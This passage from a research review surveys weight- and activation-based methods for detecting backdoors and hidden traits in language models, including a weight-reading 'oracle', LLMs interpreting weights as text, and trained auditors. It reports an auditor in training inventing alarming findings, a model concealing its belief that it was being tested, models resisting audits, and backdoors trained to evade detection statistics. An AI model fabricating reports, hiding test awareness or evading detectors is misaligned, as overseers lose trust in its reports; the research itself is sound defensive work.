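Earlier work on neurons provided some evidence of this. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that the most important neurons for safety overlapped substantially with those for helpfulness but were distinct from those for abilities such as reasoning. When the researchers gave the shared neurons the activations they have after helpfulness training, the models became less safe. The reverse change made the models less helpful. The researchers could also use the same neurons to predict whether a reply would be harmful before the model wrote it.

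The unlearning results suggest a further test for pruning. Researchers could fine-tune a pruned model to answer one kind of harmful request and see whether it starts answering other kinds. If it did, the pruning would have made harmful answers harder to produce without removing the ability.

### Training a language model to recognise backdoors

After comparing neurons, someone still has to interpret the results. In Diff Interpretation Tuning, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to describe in words how fine-tuning had changed their own weights. Other researchers have detected poisoned LoRA adapters from weight statistics such as singular values, without running the model. But Pitzalis and colleagues (2026) found that high accuracy on familiar attacks didn't carry over to new ones.

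Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, describe a detector that needs neither the original model nor any examples of backdoors. They fine-tuned a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to read the weights of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters each. Each row of a weight matrix becomes a vector, labelled with the matrix it came from, that the language model processes like a token.

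The first experiment tested whether the language model could use the weights to predict what a tiny transformer would do. When it had to reproduce a whole MLP block in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 45%. A classifier that saw only the block's input reached 45.1%, because the block adds its result to that input. The language model had apparently learned to rely on the input in the same way. When it performed one matrix calculation at a time and ordinary code handled the steps in between, accuracy rose to 99% on transformers it hadn't seen.

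To build the backdoor detector, which they call an oracle, they trained the language model to answer questions such as whether a network had dead neurons. Its training set contained about 4,400 transformers with various harmless faults and no backdoors. They tested it on 50 clean and 50 backdoored transformers and combined its answers to 13 questions into one suspicion score.

They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table compares the oracle with a score the researchers designed by hand from attention weights and singular values.

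| Backdoor | Handmade score | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger is the first token | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Same, but trained to evade the handmade statistics | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Same, but with a much weaker effect | 0.445 | 0.774 |
| Trigger is the last token, which largely bypasses attention | 0.516 | 0.744 |

The oracle scored 0.81 on a mixture of all four attack types. The paper's headline figure of 0.93 comes from five runs on the first type alone, where the handmade score did about as well. The oracle's advantage over the handmade score is that its performance doesn't drop sharply when the attack changes.

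The detector would still raise too many false alarms to be useful by itself. At the setting that caught 94% of first-token backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean models. If 10 models in 1,000 had such backdoors, it would flag about 9 of them along with 198 clean ones.

Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle detects statistical signs of a backdoor, not its mechanism. One of their experiments supports this. When they started the oracle's training from the version that could simulate transformers, its AUROC on the mixture fell from 0.81 to 0.73, so training it to calculate with the weights mostly hindered its recognition of unusual ones.

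These tiny transformers have a vocabulary of only 1,000 tokens, so a behavioural test could find the trigger by trying every token in its position. The method would be much more useful on large models, but feeding in all of a model's weights becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

### Giving a language model the weights as text

General-purpose language models can read some weights without special training. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises the first report of this, in which Takehi and colleagues at MIT printed the weights of small networks as text and asked GPT-6 Astra what the networks did. Without tools, the model correctly named the game each of four networks had learned to play. It also identified the training language of three character-level language models, each with 7.2 million parameters, from their middle layers.

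Network size seems to matter a great deal when a model reads weights without tools. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study by Liu and Yang in which GPT-6 Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457.

A correct answer might also come from recognising a familiar kind of network. Ahmed (2026) tested this in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, using Claude Opus 5.5 and image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters. The model had no tools, and the prompt did not give the dataset or class names. The table shows the model's answers for one architecture.

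| What the network had learned | Network's accuracy | Answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (vehicles and animals) | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, with the outputs reordered | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, with the weights then shuffled | 8% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Japanese characters | 98% | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 80% |
| Fast food | 55% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |

In the reordered network, Claude found the four vehicle outputs in their new positions, so it was reading real structure in the last layer. But it named the classes as if they were still in CIFAR-10's usual order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. For example, it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse. In another test, on a satellite-image classifier with 99.6% accuracy, it described the classes as animals and called the output for trees "frog".

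Claude's calculations were often good. For example, it correctly inferred from one network's normalisation layers that the network had stopped training after three updates. These layers keep a running variance that starts at 1 and retains 90% of its old value at each update. If new data add little, three updates leave 0.9<sup>3</sup> = 0.729, which is close to the values in the network.

Ahmed found no evidence that Claude followed signals through the whole network, and concludes that it combined local arithmetic with its memory of well-known datasets. Most of the tests ran only once, though, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. The study also doesn't refute the MIT results, which came from a different model. In the game experiment, the prompt labelled the inputs, for instance as obstacles or rewards.

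The results are much better with tools. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, let GPT-6 Astra write programs to analyse small networks and run each network up to 50 times. They sorted the tasks by what determined the correct answer. The table shows passes out of attempts for the three kinds that involve analysing a network.

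| Task | Weights alone | Weights and a stated statistical model | Behaviour on unseen real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a property, such as the largest possible output | 40/40 | 20/20 | 65/126 |
| Diagnose a planted fault | 9/9 | 99/112 | none |
| Verify a claim, such as that two networks agree | 15/15 | none | 32/57 |

GPT-6 Astra solved every task in which the weights alone determined the answer, but only slightly more than half of those that depended on real data it hadn't seen. Some failures came from assuming that networks with similar weights would behave alike. The researchers made tasks harder until the model began to fail, so the pass rates understate what it can do on easier ones. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did much better on a sample from the hardest tasks.

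### Behaviour that nobody planted

Few of these studies discovered a behaviour that researchers didn't already know about. The unlearning study comes closest, since the models' developers had presumably meant to remove the knowledge. In a smaller example, Gao and colleagues used the weights of a bracket circuit in a sparse model to predict a mistake that ordinary models also make. Earlier work had found the image-classifier shortcuts, such as using graffiti to recognise freight cars.

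Broad traits of a model's character seem harder to find in weights. Ahmed's description of the MIT report notes that GPT-6 Astra couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (too eager to please its user). It could tell when it was allowed to inspect their attention patterns, which come from running the models.

Activations have already revealed a trait in a leading model that nobody had deliberately planted. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. They used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked these cases with other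 methods. Auditors with these descriptions also outperformed the baselines on a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

Activations have an advantage over weights for investigating a particular incident. Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and the weights are the same before, during and after the incident. Weights are more useful for finding triggers that nobody has tried. For example, a monitor that reads activations might not detect the Israeli-food backdoor until someone mentions 2027.

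Purely behavioural audits have a similar blind spot, and models can also learn to resist them. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, cite a benchmark on which current auditing systems largely failed against such models. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to be a better auditor, and it reached a quality score of 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

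The first attempts to train the auditor failed because it learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. The training had to include models with no planted behaviour to keep false alarms low. An auditor trained to read weights could learn the same habits, and its mistakes would be harder to notice because few people could check its readings.
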